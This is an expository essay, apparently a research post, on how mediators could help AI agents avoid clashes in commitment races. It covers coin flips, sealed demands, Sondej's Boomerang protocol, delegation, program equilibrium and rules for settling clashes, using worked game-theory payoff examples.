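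People usually follow such recommendations, but not always. In Duffy and Feltovich's *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), subjects played a version of Chicken in which each player's expected payoff is 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium and 6 if both follow a fair coin. Subjects followed recommendations more often than chance in nearly all cases, though never all the time. They were less willing when the recommended outcomes gave them less than playing without a mediator, even if obeying was an equilibrium. In a similar game in Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), subjects were also reluctant to follow some recommendations. The scheme worked when the same subjects played against robots that always obeyed, which suggests they had doubted that human opponents would obey. A mediator for AI agents might reduce that doubt by letting each agent verify that the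 other will follow the recommendation.

A second problem is that the loser may resent the result. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, varied how much the favoured and unfavoured players received. The favoured player nearly always followed the recommendation. The unfavoured player disobeyed more often when the gap was larger and when they gave up less by disobeying. A coin flip that gives one side 80 and the other 20 has a larger gap than a 60–40 flip, and the loser gives up less by refusing. AI agents may not share this human dislike of unequal outcomes, but an agent trained to refuse unfair demands might refuse 20 even after a fair flip.

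The mediator can make unequal outcomes rarer by sending each agent a private recommendation. Suppose it announces that 20 percent of the time it will tell A to demand 60 and B to demand 40, 20 percent of the time it will do the reverse, and otherwise it will tell both to demand 40. An agent told to demand 60 knows that the other will demand 40, so it obeys. An agent told to demand 40 knows there is a one in four chance that the other was told to demand 60. Obeying is worth 47.5 on average and demanding 60 is worth 45, so it obeys too. Each agent still expects 50 on average, but now both get 50 in 60 percent of cases. The drawback is that the recommendations must stay secret, because B will demand 60 if it learns that the mediator told A to demand 40.

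The agents might also worry that the mediator's coin isn't fair. They can flip it themselves if each publishes the hash of a random number and they later reveal and combine the numbers. But the last agent to reveal can work out the result beforehand and stay silent if it would lose. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) reduces this risk by using a first round of reveals to randomise the order of the second, which makes it hard for any agent to arrange to be last. With only two agents, the mediator can rule that an agent that stays silent loses the flip.

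### Signs that the design is failing

Leaks can show up in the pattern of demands. If there is no coin and the seals hold, A's demand in a given round should not help predict B's, once the mediator allows for each agent's habits. If each demands 60 a fifth of the time, they should both demand it, and so clash, in about 4 percent of rounds. If they never clash over hundreds of rounds, even though each sometimes demands 60, they are probably learning something about each other's demands. However, agents that have settled on a convention such as taking turns would produce the same pattern.

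Even if the mediator keeps A's demand secret, B may be able to predict it by running a copy of A. Agents that worry about this may hide their reasoning or go back to committing early.

If agents wait until the last few seconds to submit, and late submitters do better, they are probably picking up information while they wait. If A tends to submit quickly when it demands 60, just knowing that A has submitted may reveal something about its demand. The mediator can hide who has submitted, make all submissions the same length, and open them only at the deadline, even if both arrive early. It should also look into missing submissions, because Sun and colleagues warn that an agent might flood the network so that the other's commitment never reaches the mediator.

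Agents may also announce their demands beforehand. A published hash makes this easier, because A can show B its demand and salt before B has submitted, and B can check them against the hash. A has then used the mediator's own tools to make a commitment that B can see. Letting agents replace their submissions until the deadline prevents this, since A could still swap its 60 for a 40 after showing it. For the same reason, a trusted server should give no receipt that proves what an agent submitted. The cooling-off periods in the next section also delay when commitments bind, but they let agents see each other's commitments first.

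An announced commitment can work even without proof. With a 60–40 split, A only has to convince B that there is more than a one-in-five chance A is committed. But if both agents announce 60 and neither believes the other, they clash.

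## Using a cooling-off period and a public order

Sealed submission hides A's demand from B until it is too late for B to give way, but by then it is also too late to avoid a clash. The Boomerang protocol lets agents see each other's commitments before the commitments bind. Each agent publishes its commitment, waits for a fixed delay, and then keeps or withdraws it. The mediator records who published first, and the agent that published second gets a safe way to back down.

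Filip Sondej worked on the protocol during SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and published it on 30 May 2023. Its name comes from Chicken, the game in which two drivers are on a collision course. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In Sondej's version, the wheel flies back and the driver gets one last chance to catch it.

The mediator could be a powerful international body or a blockchain such as Ethereum. It must establish an agreed time for every publication, and committing through it must be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. Sondej thinks the second requirement is the hardest part of the proposal.

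### The four rules

1. **Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time.** If the delay is an hour, a commitment published at noon binds at one o'clock, and its maker can't make it bind sooner. If it could, agents would race to end the delay.
2. **The final decision stays secret until the delay ends.** Before then, the agent sends the mediator a salted hash of its decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it reveals the decision afterwards, as in commit-reveal. Without the hash, A could show at once that it would keep its commitment, and agents would race to do so. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so A can't safely share it with B.
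3. **A decision may depend only on commitments that bind earlier.** If A published first, B can decide to withdraw if A keeps its commitment, but A can't make its decision depend on B's. If both could, their decisions might refer to each other in a circle, and neither agent would be the one expected to give way.
4. **B may let A's decision depend on a later commitment of B's, and A may refuse.** Without this rule, A couldn't safely give up its lead in return for a better deal, because B could break its side of the deal once A had withdrawn. A may refuse because being unable to react to B is an advantage, as it makes A's commitment more credible.

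Sondej's aim is to have a single race, at the very start, after which nothing depends on speed.

### Avoiding the collision

Sondej tests the rules on a game of Chicken with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| **A swerves** | −20, 10 | −20, −20 |

The cars will meet after three minutes, and the delay is one minute.

| Time | Event |
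|---|---|
| 0:01 | A publishes "I dare", which will bind at 1:01 |
| 0:02 | B, which hasn't yet seen A's commitment, publishes "I dare", which will bind at 1:02 |
| 0:53 | B sends the hash of "if A keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine" |
| 0:55 | A sends the hash of "I keep mine" |
| 1:04 | B reveals its decision |
| 1:07 | A reveals its decision, so A's commitment binds and B's lapses |

A gets 10 and B gets −20. If both commitments had bound on publication, each agent would have got −100.

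B's conditional decision is safe. If A keeps its commitment, B gets −20 instead of the −100 it would get by daring regardless. If A withdraws, B's commitment stands and B gets 10, as it would by daring regardless. Daring regardless can therefore help B only if A expects it and withdraws as a result.

Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will dare regardless. Keeping the commitment gives A an expected payoff of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. Withdrawing gives A −20, because B's commitment then stands and A has to swerve. A should therefore keep its commitment if *q* is below about 27 percent.

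### Bargaining during the delay

Hasty commitments can produce poor results even when nobody crashes, and the fourth rule lets agents improve on them. In Sondej's second run, B notices at 0:37 that both cars could stop, and it publishes a new tentative commitment that would become binding at 1:37. Under it, if A withdraws, B will stop, publicly declare A the braver driver and pay A one unit. B also lets A's decision depend on this offer.

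A now seals a different decision, to withdraw if B keeps the offer. A reveals this at 1:07, and B then has to choose between keeping the offer, which gives it −1, and going back to −20. At 1:31 B seals its decision to keep the offer, and it reveals this at 1:39. A ends up with 11 instead of 10, and B with −1 instead of −20.

The example needs one correction. B's sealed decision about its original commitment is still "if A keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine". Since A withdraws, B remains committed to dare even though it has also promised to stop. B should withdraw its original commitment unconditionally, or the mediator should let the new commitment replace it.

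The deal also opens a second negotiation, over the price. Without the payment, stopping would give A 10 and B 0, so B gains from the deal at any price below 20. A can refuse the first offer and wait for a better one, but if it refuses too late there may be no time for another. Sondej suggests a cut-off for offers and a minimum wait before A may refuse one, so that both know which offer is the last. This favours B, because A does best to accept even a small final payment.

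Agents could also create a circle of decisions that depend on each other. In Sondej's simplest fix, if B lets A's decision depend on a commitment B will make later, B gives up the right to make that commitment depend on anything that becomes binding in between. Sondej isn't sure that this is enough for more complicated chains.

### The race to publish first

Boomerang does not remove the first-mover advantage. In this example, publishing first is worth 30 units more than publishing second. An agent loses almost nothing by publishing a high demand, since it can still withdraw, so every agent should publish one as early as it can.

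In the example with 100 units, an agent with an even chance of being first gets 50 on average if the second agent always gives way. This is more than it could expect from sealed submission, which is 48 with demands of 60 and 40, and 32 with demands of 80 and 20. But an agent that is reliably faster will get the larger share every time.

On a blockchain, an agent's place in the order depends on when its transaction enters a block. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* considers it legitimate for honest users to compete for an earlier place, and its commit-reveal protocol deliberately preserves that competition. Under Boomerang, the competition would decide who gets the larger share, and the operators who order transactions could sell first place. A mediator could reduce the value of speed by treating all commitments published within the same hour as tied and ordering them at random. A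 fast agent would then gain only if its rival missed the hour.

B also has to take the public order into account. Sondej expects a convention to develop in which the first agent dares and the second makes a conditional decision. But agents that follow Yudkowsky's refusal policy would sometimes reject an unfair demand even when they came second.

Other agents might dare even when they publish second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. In the Chicken example, B loses an extra 80 units in the crash by doing so. If later opponents give way even when they published first, B gains 30 units each time, so three such encounters more than make up for the loss. Sondej considers making agents anonymous, but this would destroy good reputations too. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents would not help, because a new identity would become a warning sign.

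### Making a decision credible too early

The protocol works only if neither agent can prove its final decision before the delay ends. Sondej points out that a proxy could get around this. B announces that it will dare whatever A does, then pays a trusted third party to salt and hash that decision and send it in B's name. The proxy never reveals the salt, so nobody can use it to cancel the commitment. If A trusts the proxy enough to put *q* above 27 percent, A will withdraw. A could hire a proxy too, and the two agents would then race to hire one first. Sondej leaves open how to stop this.

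As with sealed demands, the mediator could let agents replace their hashes until the delay ends. This would help unless B could prove that it had handed over its only means of sending a replacement. It would also address Sondej's concern that agents might race to send their hashes, since a hash sent immediately after publishing is weak evidence that the agent intends to keep its commitment. Sondej's remedy is to accept hashes only after part of the delay has passed.

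The order in which agents reveal their decisions also matters. In the first run, B reveals at 1:04 and A at 1:07. Suppose B had revealed that it would dare regardless. If failing to reveal cancels a commitment, A could avoid the crash by staying silent, getting −20 instead of −100. B would get 10, which would give it a reason to dare regardless and reveal quickly. The mediator should make A reveal first, or hold both decisions on a trusted server and open A's before B's.

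Sondej also considered a version without hashes, in which the mediator issues a random number when the delay ends and each agent must quote it in its final decision, so that no agent can finalise a decision early. But B might still rush to dare, hoping that A would hear of it before deciding. To prevent this, the mediator would have to hold back B's number until A had decided. On a large network where any two agents might clash, it would have to postpone every commitment.

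None of these measures hides what kind of agent B is. *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, separates formal pre-commitment, such as paying a deposit or rewriting one's code, from effective pre-commitment, which is whatever an agent is going to do. Boomerang delays only formal commitments. If A can read B's code and see that B always dares, A will withdraw without needing to see B's decision.

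### Other ways to use the waiting period

Some stock exchanges have a similar waiting period. Before the market opens, traders can publicly post, change and withdraw orders, and only the orders still posted at the opening are binding. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) uses this as an example of a game in which players revise their planned actions at random moments before a deadline. It proves that games like Chicken almost always have a single equilibrium outcome under these rules. If the payoffs are symmetric, the player with fewer chances to revise gets the outcome it prefers.

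Suppose that A gets one chance a minute to revise, on average, and B gets two, and that both currently plan to dare. With the payoffs above, A prefers holding out to swerving until 32 seconds before the deadline, but B does so only until 44 seconds before it. B knows that A can hold out longer, so B swerves much earlier.

A mediator that let agents revise in public would therefore reward slow connections, and agents might slow their own deliberately. Boomerang avoids this by sealing the final decisions. In the theory of Calcagno and colleagues, plans that the other player can't see aren't binding.

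A mediator could instead charge agents for changing their announced plans. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, models players who announce actions before a deadline and pay more to change them as the deadline approaches. With two players who can revise often enough, the order and timing of their moves don't affect the outcome, except in special cases.

The player with less to gain from backing down wins. Suppose that swerving to avoid a collision would save A 80 units but B only 50. Once the fee for swerving passes 50, B will no longer swerve, but A still would. A foresees this and swerves at the outset, when there is no fee.

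This removes the reward for speed but favors the agent that would lose less from a collision, so agents would have reason to make themselves harder to hurt. The order can still matter if the two agents have exactly the same stakes. It can also matter with three or more agents, however often they can revise.

### When a delay is better than opening together

The strongest case for Boomerang is an unforeseeable clash between commitments. Suppose A commits to running a factory at full power all winter, and B commits to closing the power station that supplies it. With sealed submission, they might discover the problem only after both commitments bind. Boomerang's delay gives them time to discover it, and B can withdraw. B could also have committed in advance to give way whenever it came second, but as Sondej points out, it would then have had to list every commitment that might conflict with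 its own.

The public order also helps when many agents commit at once. Suppose A, B and C publish demands for 60, 30 and 30 units of the same 100, in that order. C can decide to withdraw if both A and B keep their demands, and then use the 10 units they leave. With sealed demands, the three would have learned that the total was 120 only after all were bound.

The delay must give agents enough time to notice a commitment, work out its consequences and send a decision, and it must end before they act. In Sondej's example, a commitment published after 2:00 would bind only after the cars had met. When there is too little time for such a delay, agents need a faster method. If two agents already know what they are dividing, a coin flip before sealed submission gives the same average of 50 units without rewarding the faster agent.

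## Letting the mediator act for both sides

A coin flip before sealed submission works only if each agent expects the other to obey it. A mediator can remove doubt about obedience by submitting the demands itself. Under delegation, each agent either acts alone or hands its choice to the mediator, which has published what it will do in every case. If both A and B delegate, the mediator can flip a coin and demand 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser, so each expects 50. The case where only one delegates is difficult.

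### A mediator as a published rule

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, restates the standard definition of a mediator from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. For every group of agents that might delegate to it, a mediator specifies which actions it will take for the group's members, or with what odds it will choose among several. Formally, it assigns to each non-empty set *T* of agents a probability distribution over the joint actions of *T*'s members. Agents outside *T* choose for themselves. With two agents, A and B, the mediator covers three cases: both delegate, only A does, or only B does.

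A mediator gives every agent one new option, "delegate". The mediator's rule is a mediated equilibrium if no agent can do better by acting alone when all the others delegate.

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the computing cluster from earlier. The mediator helps maintain the cluster on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and free-rides on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

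| | B helps | B free-rides | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 | 0, 60 |
| **A free-rides** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| **A delegates** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A does at least as well by delegating as by free-riding, and 30 units better if B delegates too. The mediator can't force either agent to join, but neither agent does worse by joining.

A mediator can do more than a coin because its rule can respond to a refusal. In an example from Davis and colleagues, each of several jobs has to run on one of two machines. Suppose there are ten jobs. The first machine always takes 1.1 minutes. The second is instant unless all ten jobs use it, in which case each takes 1 minute. Each job finishes sooner on the second machine whatever the others do, so they all use it and wait a minute. Tossing a coin to choose a job to move wouldn't help, because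 that job would wait 1.1 minutes if it moved and only 1 if it stayed. If all ten jobs delegate to a mediator, it sends one of them, chosen at random, to the first machine, which cuts the average wait to 0.11 minutes. If one job refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the other nine to the second machine, so the refuser waits at least a minute whichever machine it uses.

That threat has limits. In another of their examples, a small job and a large job share a fast machine and a slow one. The total wait, weighted by size, is lowest if the small job takes the slow machine and waits 3.83 units of time. But the small job can always use the fast machine, where it waits at most 3.41 even if the large job is there, so it won't delegate to a mediator that makes it wait longer than that on average. The best arrangement it will accept has a weighted total wait about 21 percent higher than the lowest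 possible.

With more than two agents, a group may also leave together. Tennenholtz reports a result for symmetric games, in which all *n* agents have the same options and payoffs. If *k*! (the product of the whole numbers up to *k*) divides *n*, a mediator can achieve the best total payoff while ensuring that no group of up to *k* agents can gain by leaving. This covers groups of up to five among 120 agents, but only up to two among 100, because 3! = 6 doesn't divide 100. The result leaves open whether larger groups could gain by leaving.

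### Which outcomes conditional commitments can support

Agents could also try to get the same results by making their commitments depend on each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that such commitments can be consistent with two outcomes, or with none. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

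Kalai and colleagues' solution is to let a commitment depend on the other side's submitted commitment, not on the resulting action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards a tough one. Each pairing of lawyers therefore has exactly one outcome, and both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

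Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of such commitments that can support every feasible and individually rational outcome in equilibrium. Each player can also decline to commit. An outcome is feasible if some lottery over the players' actions produces it on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself when the other tries to minimize its payoff. The result is called a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it.

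In the 100-unit example, the worst B can do to A is to demand 60, which leaves A with 40. Conditional commitments can therefore support any division from 60–40 to 40–60. They can also support wasteful agreements, such as a lottery in which the agents clash 20 percent of the time and otherwise take turns getting 60. Each then averages exactly 40, and neither can gain by deviating. With demands of 80 and 20, the possible divisions run from 80–20 to 20–80, and the agents could clash up to 60 percent of the time under such a lottery.

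In the proof, each player submits three things:

1. A description of a lottery over outcomes.
2. A random number between 0 and 1.
3. A fallback action.

If the two lotteries match, the players add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. As long as B's number is random, A's choice of number can't influence the draw. If the lotteries don't match, both players take their fallback actions.

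The fallback keeps players from submitting a lottery that suits them better. In a commitment race, the fallback that limits the other agent's payoff is a demand for 60. So if A submits a 60–40 division in its own favour and B submits an even one, both fall back to demanding 60 and get nothing. On the cluster, the same mismatch would only return both agents to the 20 they started with.

Kalai and colleagues recognise that the number of equilibria is a problem. They compare it to a property sale in an office with a huge stock of contracts, where the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. It is hard to imagine them choosing the same contract without talking, but fairly likely if they talk beforehand. Agents in a commitment race would use that conversation to compete, and A would want to be the first to announce that it will sign only the 60–40 contract.

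Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proves that someone who designs the commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. This rules out clashes but doesn't settle who gets 60, because in the example every division of the full 100 units is efficient.

The theorem also assumes that a player who declines to commit keeps its action private, so the other player's commitment can't depend on it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that locks in 60 and shows its rival that it has done so.

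### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents might be able to make conditional commitments without a mediator, because they are software and can inspect each other. In Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Neither gains by submitting a different program, so both cooperate, even if they play only once.

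*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile version, because two programs written for the same purpose would defect against each other if their code differed by a single space. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that is certain to end, since every level has some chance of cooperating outright. Each earlier level then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate.

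In the 100-unit game, a program like this would demand 40 with a small probability and otherwise copy the other side's demand. Two such programs would get 50 each. Against an agent that has locked in 60, the program would nearly always copy the 60 and clash.

Programs also have trouble sharing something that can't be split, such as a single licence. If each program flips its own coin to decide whether to insist, exactly one insists only half the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's result covers only outcomes in which the players randomise independently. In one of their games, programs can give each player a payoff of at most 3.125, while commitments that include a joint lottery can give each player 5. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can, unless they have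 a shared source of randomness.

Private information is another obstacle. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The second country may be strong or weak, and if it could prove its strength, the first would offer it more. But inspectors who confirmed its strength would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. The second country therefore refuses inspection, and if it is strong, the two go to war.

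DiGiovanni and Clifton add commitments to disclose information. Each agent reveals its own only if the other has committed to do the same and to play its part in an agreed plan, which here would include leaving the weak point alone. An agent that submits a different commitment learns nothing and faces the agreed punishment. With these commitments, agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it expects to get when punished. They don't need a third party, but they do need a shared random signal, which could come from nature.

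They call this an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can meet. Each agent would have to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour, without exposing its private information. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other but can report only what their commitments allow. Agents from different developers might also have incompatible commitments, or aim for different outcomes that each regards as fair.

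A mediator that acts for two agents can't support any outcome that their own conditional commitments couldn't, because it relies on the same threat against an agent that stays out. It makes those outcomes easier to reach in four ways:

- The agents need to understand one published rule instead of one another. If 20 agents had to read each other's code, they would have to do 380 readings. With a mediator they need 20, one each.
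- Every delegation has the same format, so developers don't have to make their commitments compatible with those of every rival.
- The mediator sets a single clock, so the agents know when a delegation takes effect and which ones came before it.
- By publishing one rule, the mediator picks one outcome from the many that the folk theorem allows, and supplies the coin if there is one.

The mediator could also look at private information on the agents' behalf. The second country might let the mediator confirm its strength without telling the first about the weak point. But both sides would then have to trust the mediator.

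### When only one agent delegates

Suppose A and B can each demand 60, demand 40, or delegate to the mediator. If both delegate, each expects 50. If only B delegates, the mediator must choose B's demand without A's cooperation. It can yield by demanding 40 or fight by demanding 60.

If the mediator yields, A can profit by staying out and demanding 60. The mediator then demands 40 for B, and A gets 60 instead of the 50 it would get by joining. B has the same incentive, so joint delegation is not an equilibrium.

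Here are the payoffs with a fighting mediator:

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

If B delegates, A gets 0 by staying out and demanding 60, 40 by staying out and demanding 40, and 50 by joining, so joint delegation is now an equilibrium. Another argument for delegating applies if the agents choose at the same time and can't see each other's choices. Delegating is never worse for A than demanding 60, and is better if B delegates. If both agents therefore rule out demanding 60, delegating beats demanding 40 by 10 units whichever remaining option the other picks.

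The argument fails once A can lock in a demand for 60 and prove it to B. B can then demand 40 and get it, or delegate and get 0 because the mediator fights. So B stays out and takes 40, and A, which gets 60, has no reason to delegate either. It is therefore still an equilibrium for one side to demand 60 and the other to give way, with neither delegating, even though the mediator would fight.

With any mediator, every equilibrium of the original game survives. An agent that delegates alone gets some action it could have taken by itself, so if everyone else stays out, it gains nothing by joining. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also tested mediators on AI agents, makes the same point about social dilemmas, where it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect.

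Carrying out the threat doesn't hurt a lone delegator on the cluster, because free-riding is already B's best reply to a free-rider. In a commitment race, the threat is to fight, which is B's worst reply to an agent that has locked in 60.

The designer might let the mediator fight agents that stay out but yield to any that prove they are already locked. Every agent that wanted 60 would then lock first, which makes this a yielding mediator again. A narrower exception would cover only locks made before the mediator published its rule, since no threat can deter an agent that has already acted. But agents that expect a mediator would then hurry to lock before then.

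### Fighting only some of the time

The mediator can make joining worthwhile by fighting only some of the time. Suppose it demands 60 for a lone delegator with probability *r*, and 40 otherwise. If A stays out and demands 60, it gets 60(1 − *r*) on average. When *r* is above one in six, this is less than the 50 A would get by joining.

| Chance that the mediator fights (*r*) | A stays out and demands 60 | A stays out and demands 40 | B delegates alone against a locked 60 |
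|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 10% | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| 16.7% | 50 | 48.3 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 48 | 48 | 32 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The middle columns show A's average payoff if B delegates and A doesn't. The last column shows what delegating is worth to B if A has locked in 60. B could have got 40 by giving way instead.

A mediator that fights slightly more than one time in six applies Yudkowsky's refusal policy for its clients, since an agent with that policy accepts a demand for 60 slightly less than five times in six. The 20 percent row corresponds to a theorem by Tewolde and colleagues, who prove that a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, by reverting to that equilibrium if anyone stays out. Both agents prefer 50 each to the mixed equilibrium, in which each demands 60 a fifth of the time and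 gets 48 on average. The 60–40 equilibria can't serve as the threat, because no outcome is better for both agents than a 60–40 division.

Accidents do much less damage if the mediator fights less often. Suppose A locks in 60 without knowing that B has delegated. A mediator that always fights destroys all 100 units, while one that fights one time in six destroys about 17 on average, leaving A with 50 and B with 33.3.

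It does not change how confident B must be that A will delegate before B joins. Suppose B thinks that A has locked in 60 with probability *s* and will otherwise delegate. Compared with staying out and demanding 40, delegating gains B 10*r* if A delegates and loses B 40*r* if A is locked in. B should therefore delegate only if *s* is below one in five, whatever *r* is.

The *r* needed to deter A depends on what A would get from a clash. If A would get 30 instead of 0, *r* must be above one in three, and if A would get 50 or more, no value of *r* will deter it. The mediator must also draw its random number after A's demand is fixed, because if A can predict the draw, it will demand 60 only when the mediator is going to yield.

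As long as *r* is above zero, B gets less from delegating against a locked 60 than from giving way. Any rule that deters A from staying out therefore also gives B a reason not to join once A has locked.

### Paying the lone delegator or releasing it

A mediator with funds of its own can close this gap. Tennenholtz describes another kind of mediator, which takes no actions and only promises payments. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same service, each gets half its value. The mediator promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and promises the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first agent now does best with the fast service and the second with the slow one. They therefore choose different services, and the mediator never has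 to pay.

The same approach works when only one agent delegates. Suppose the mediator always fights, and promises to pay B 41 units if B delegates alone and the result is a clash. If A locks in 60, B gets 41 by delegating and 40 by giving way, so it delegates, and A gets 0. If A foresees this, it won't lock in 60, and the mediator pays nothing. A and B also can't profit by staging a clash to collect the 41, because they could have shared 100.

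This works only if the mediator has something worth 41 units to B that a clash wouldn't destroy. It might have that in a dispute over computing time, but no mediator could make such a promise if the clash were a war. If A had locked without knowing about the promise, the 100 units would still be lost and the mediator would also have to pay B.

A mediator can also release an agent that joins alone, instead of choosing whether to fight or yield. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trains agents to use a device of this kind. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose, and accepts or rejects the whole plan. The plan binds them only if all accept, and otherwise each acts freely. No agent has to reveal what it would do in other situations.

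In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, since an agent that rejects the plan can expect the other to defect. In a commitment race, rejecting the plan just returns both agents to the race. B loses nothing by accepting, but A's only reason to accept is the risk of a clash. An agent that thinks it will probably lock first, and expects more than 50 from the race, will refuse.

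### Delegation as a commitment

With a fighting mediator, B's delegation commits it to demanding 60 unless A joins. If B delegates first and A learns of it in time, A's best reply is to join. An agent that fears coming second can protect itself by delegating early, but only if the other side can see that it has. Delegations should therefore be public as soon as they happen, while the demands in sealed submission have to stay hidden.

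Delegation must also be irrevocable. If B can withdraw when A shows that it has locked in a demand for 60, B will withdraw and take 40. A knows this, so it will lock in the demand. The mediator would then be as weak as a third party whom the seller can buy off in Schelling's house sale.

A mediator strong enough to attract agents therefore contains a threat of its own, which can collide with other threats. If A locks in 60 at the same moment that B delegates, neither learns of the other's move in time, and a mediator that always fights will fight A. The agent that goes first can also still choose to lock in a demand, which gets it 60 if the other gives way, compared with 50 if it delegates and the other joins.

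The same collision can happen between two mediators. Suppose A delegates to one and B to another, and each mediator always demands 60 when it has only one client. Each treats the other's client as an outsider, so both demand 60 and both agents get nothing.

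## Deciding what happens when demands clash

Sealed demands can still add up to more than there is to share, and an agent that delegates can face an opponent that has already locked in a demand. The settlement rule fixes in advance what each side gets in these cases. It also affects what agents demand, because an agent that expects to do well out of a clash has little reason to avoid one. A designer should therefore consider what demands each rule would encourage. A rule can reduce the losses from a clash only if the mediator controls the 100 units or can recover some of them afterwards.

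### Splitting by formula

Suppose A and B can now demand any amount up to 100, and their demands clash if they add up to more than 100. If the mediator does nothing about a clash, each agent gets 0. When B has asked for 50, A gets 50 by asking for 50 and nothing by asking for 51. This keeps demands down, but both agents get nothing whenever one misjudges the other.

If the mediator instead splits the 100 units evenly after a clash, an agent loses nothing by demanding too much. When B has asked for 50, A gets 50 whether it asks for 51 or 100. If the only possible demands are 60 and 40, demanding 60 is 10 units better whatever the other agent does, so both agents demand 60, clash every time and get 50 each. No units are wasted, but the demands no longer matter, because the mediator has become an arbitrator that always awards 50.

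A proportional rule divides the total in proportion to the agents' demands. If the total is 100, and A asks for 100 and B asks for 50, A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. Once the demands clash, each agent's share rises with its own demand whatever the other has asked for, so both ask for 100. The rule may suit claims that the mediator can check, such as unpaid debts, but an agent that asks for 50 gets a third less than it asked for if the other asks for everything.

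| Settlement rule | Both ask for 60 | A asks for 100, B for 50 | Effect of raising a demand that already clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softening | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Even split | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | None |
| Proportional split | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 | A larger share |

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that first works out what each agent would have got if nobody had delegated. It then chooses the actions with the highest total payoff for the agents that did delegate, as long as none of them gets less than this floor. If A and B both submit 60, their floors are 0, so the mediator may divide the 100 units in any way. If it divides them evenly, both agents again have an incentive to submit 60.

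### Agreeing on what is fair

A mediator could instead divide the units according to a theory of fairness. An even split is the obvious choice when both agents value the units alike, but it is less obvious when A values every unit and B can use only 50.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the conflict payoff, which is 0 here. If A gets *x* units, B gains 100 − *x*, up to a limit of 50. When *x* is below 50, the product is 50*x*, which rises as *x* increases. When *x* is above 50, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which falls as *x* increases. The Nash solution is therefore 50 units each.

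Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 units and B at most 50, so if A gets *x* units, *x*/100 must equal (100 − *x*)/50. A therefore gets about 67 units and B about 33, two-thirds of their respective maximums.

Each solution follows a reasonable principle. If B could use all 100 units, both would give 50 each. Reducing B's capacity to 50 removes only outcomes that neither solution picked, and Nash held that losing unchosen options shouldn't change the answer. Kalai and Smorodinsky held that an agent's share should reflect its best possible outcome, which for B has halved.

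If A is sure of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B is sure of the Nash solution, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50. These demands clash, and each agent thinks the other is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that go to war because one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying. By these standards, A would punish B for asking for 50, and B would punish A for asking for 67.

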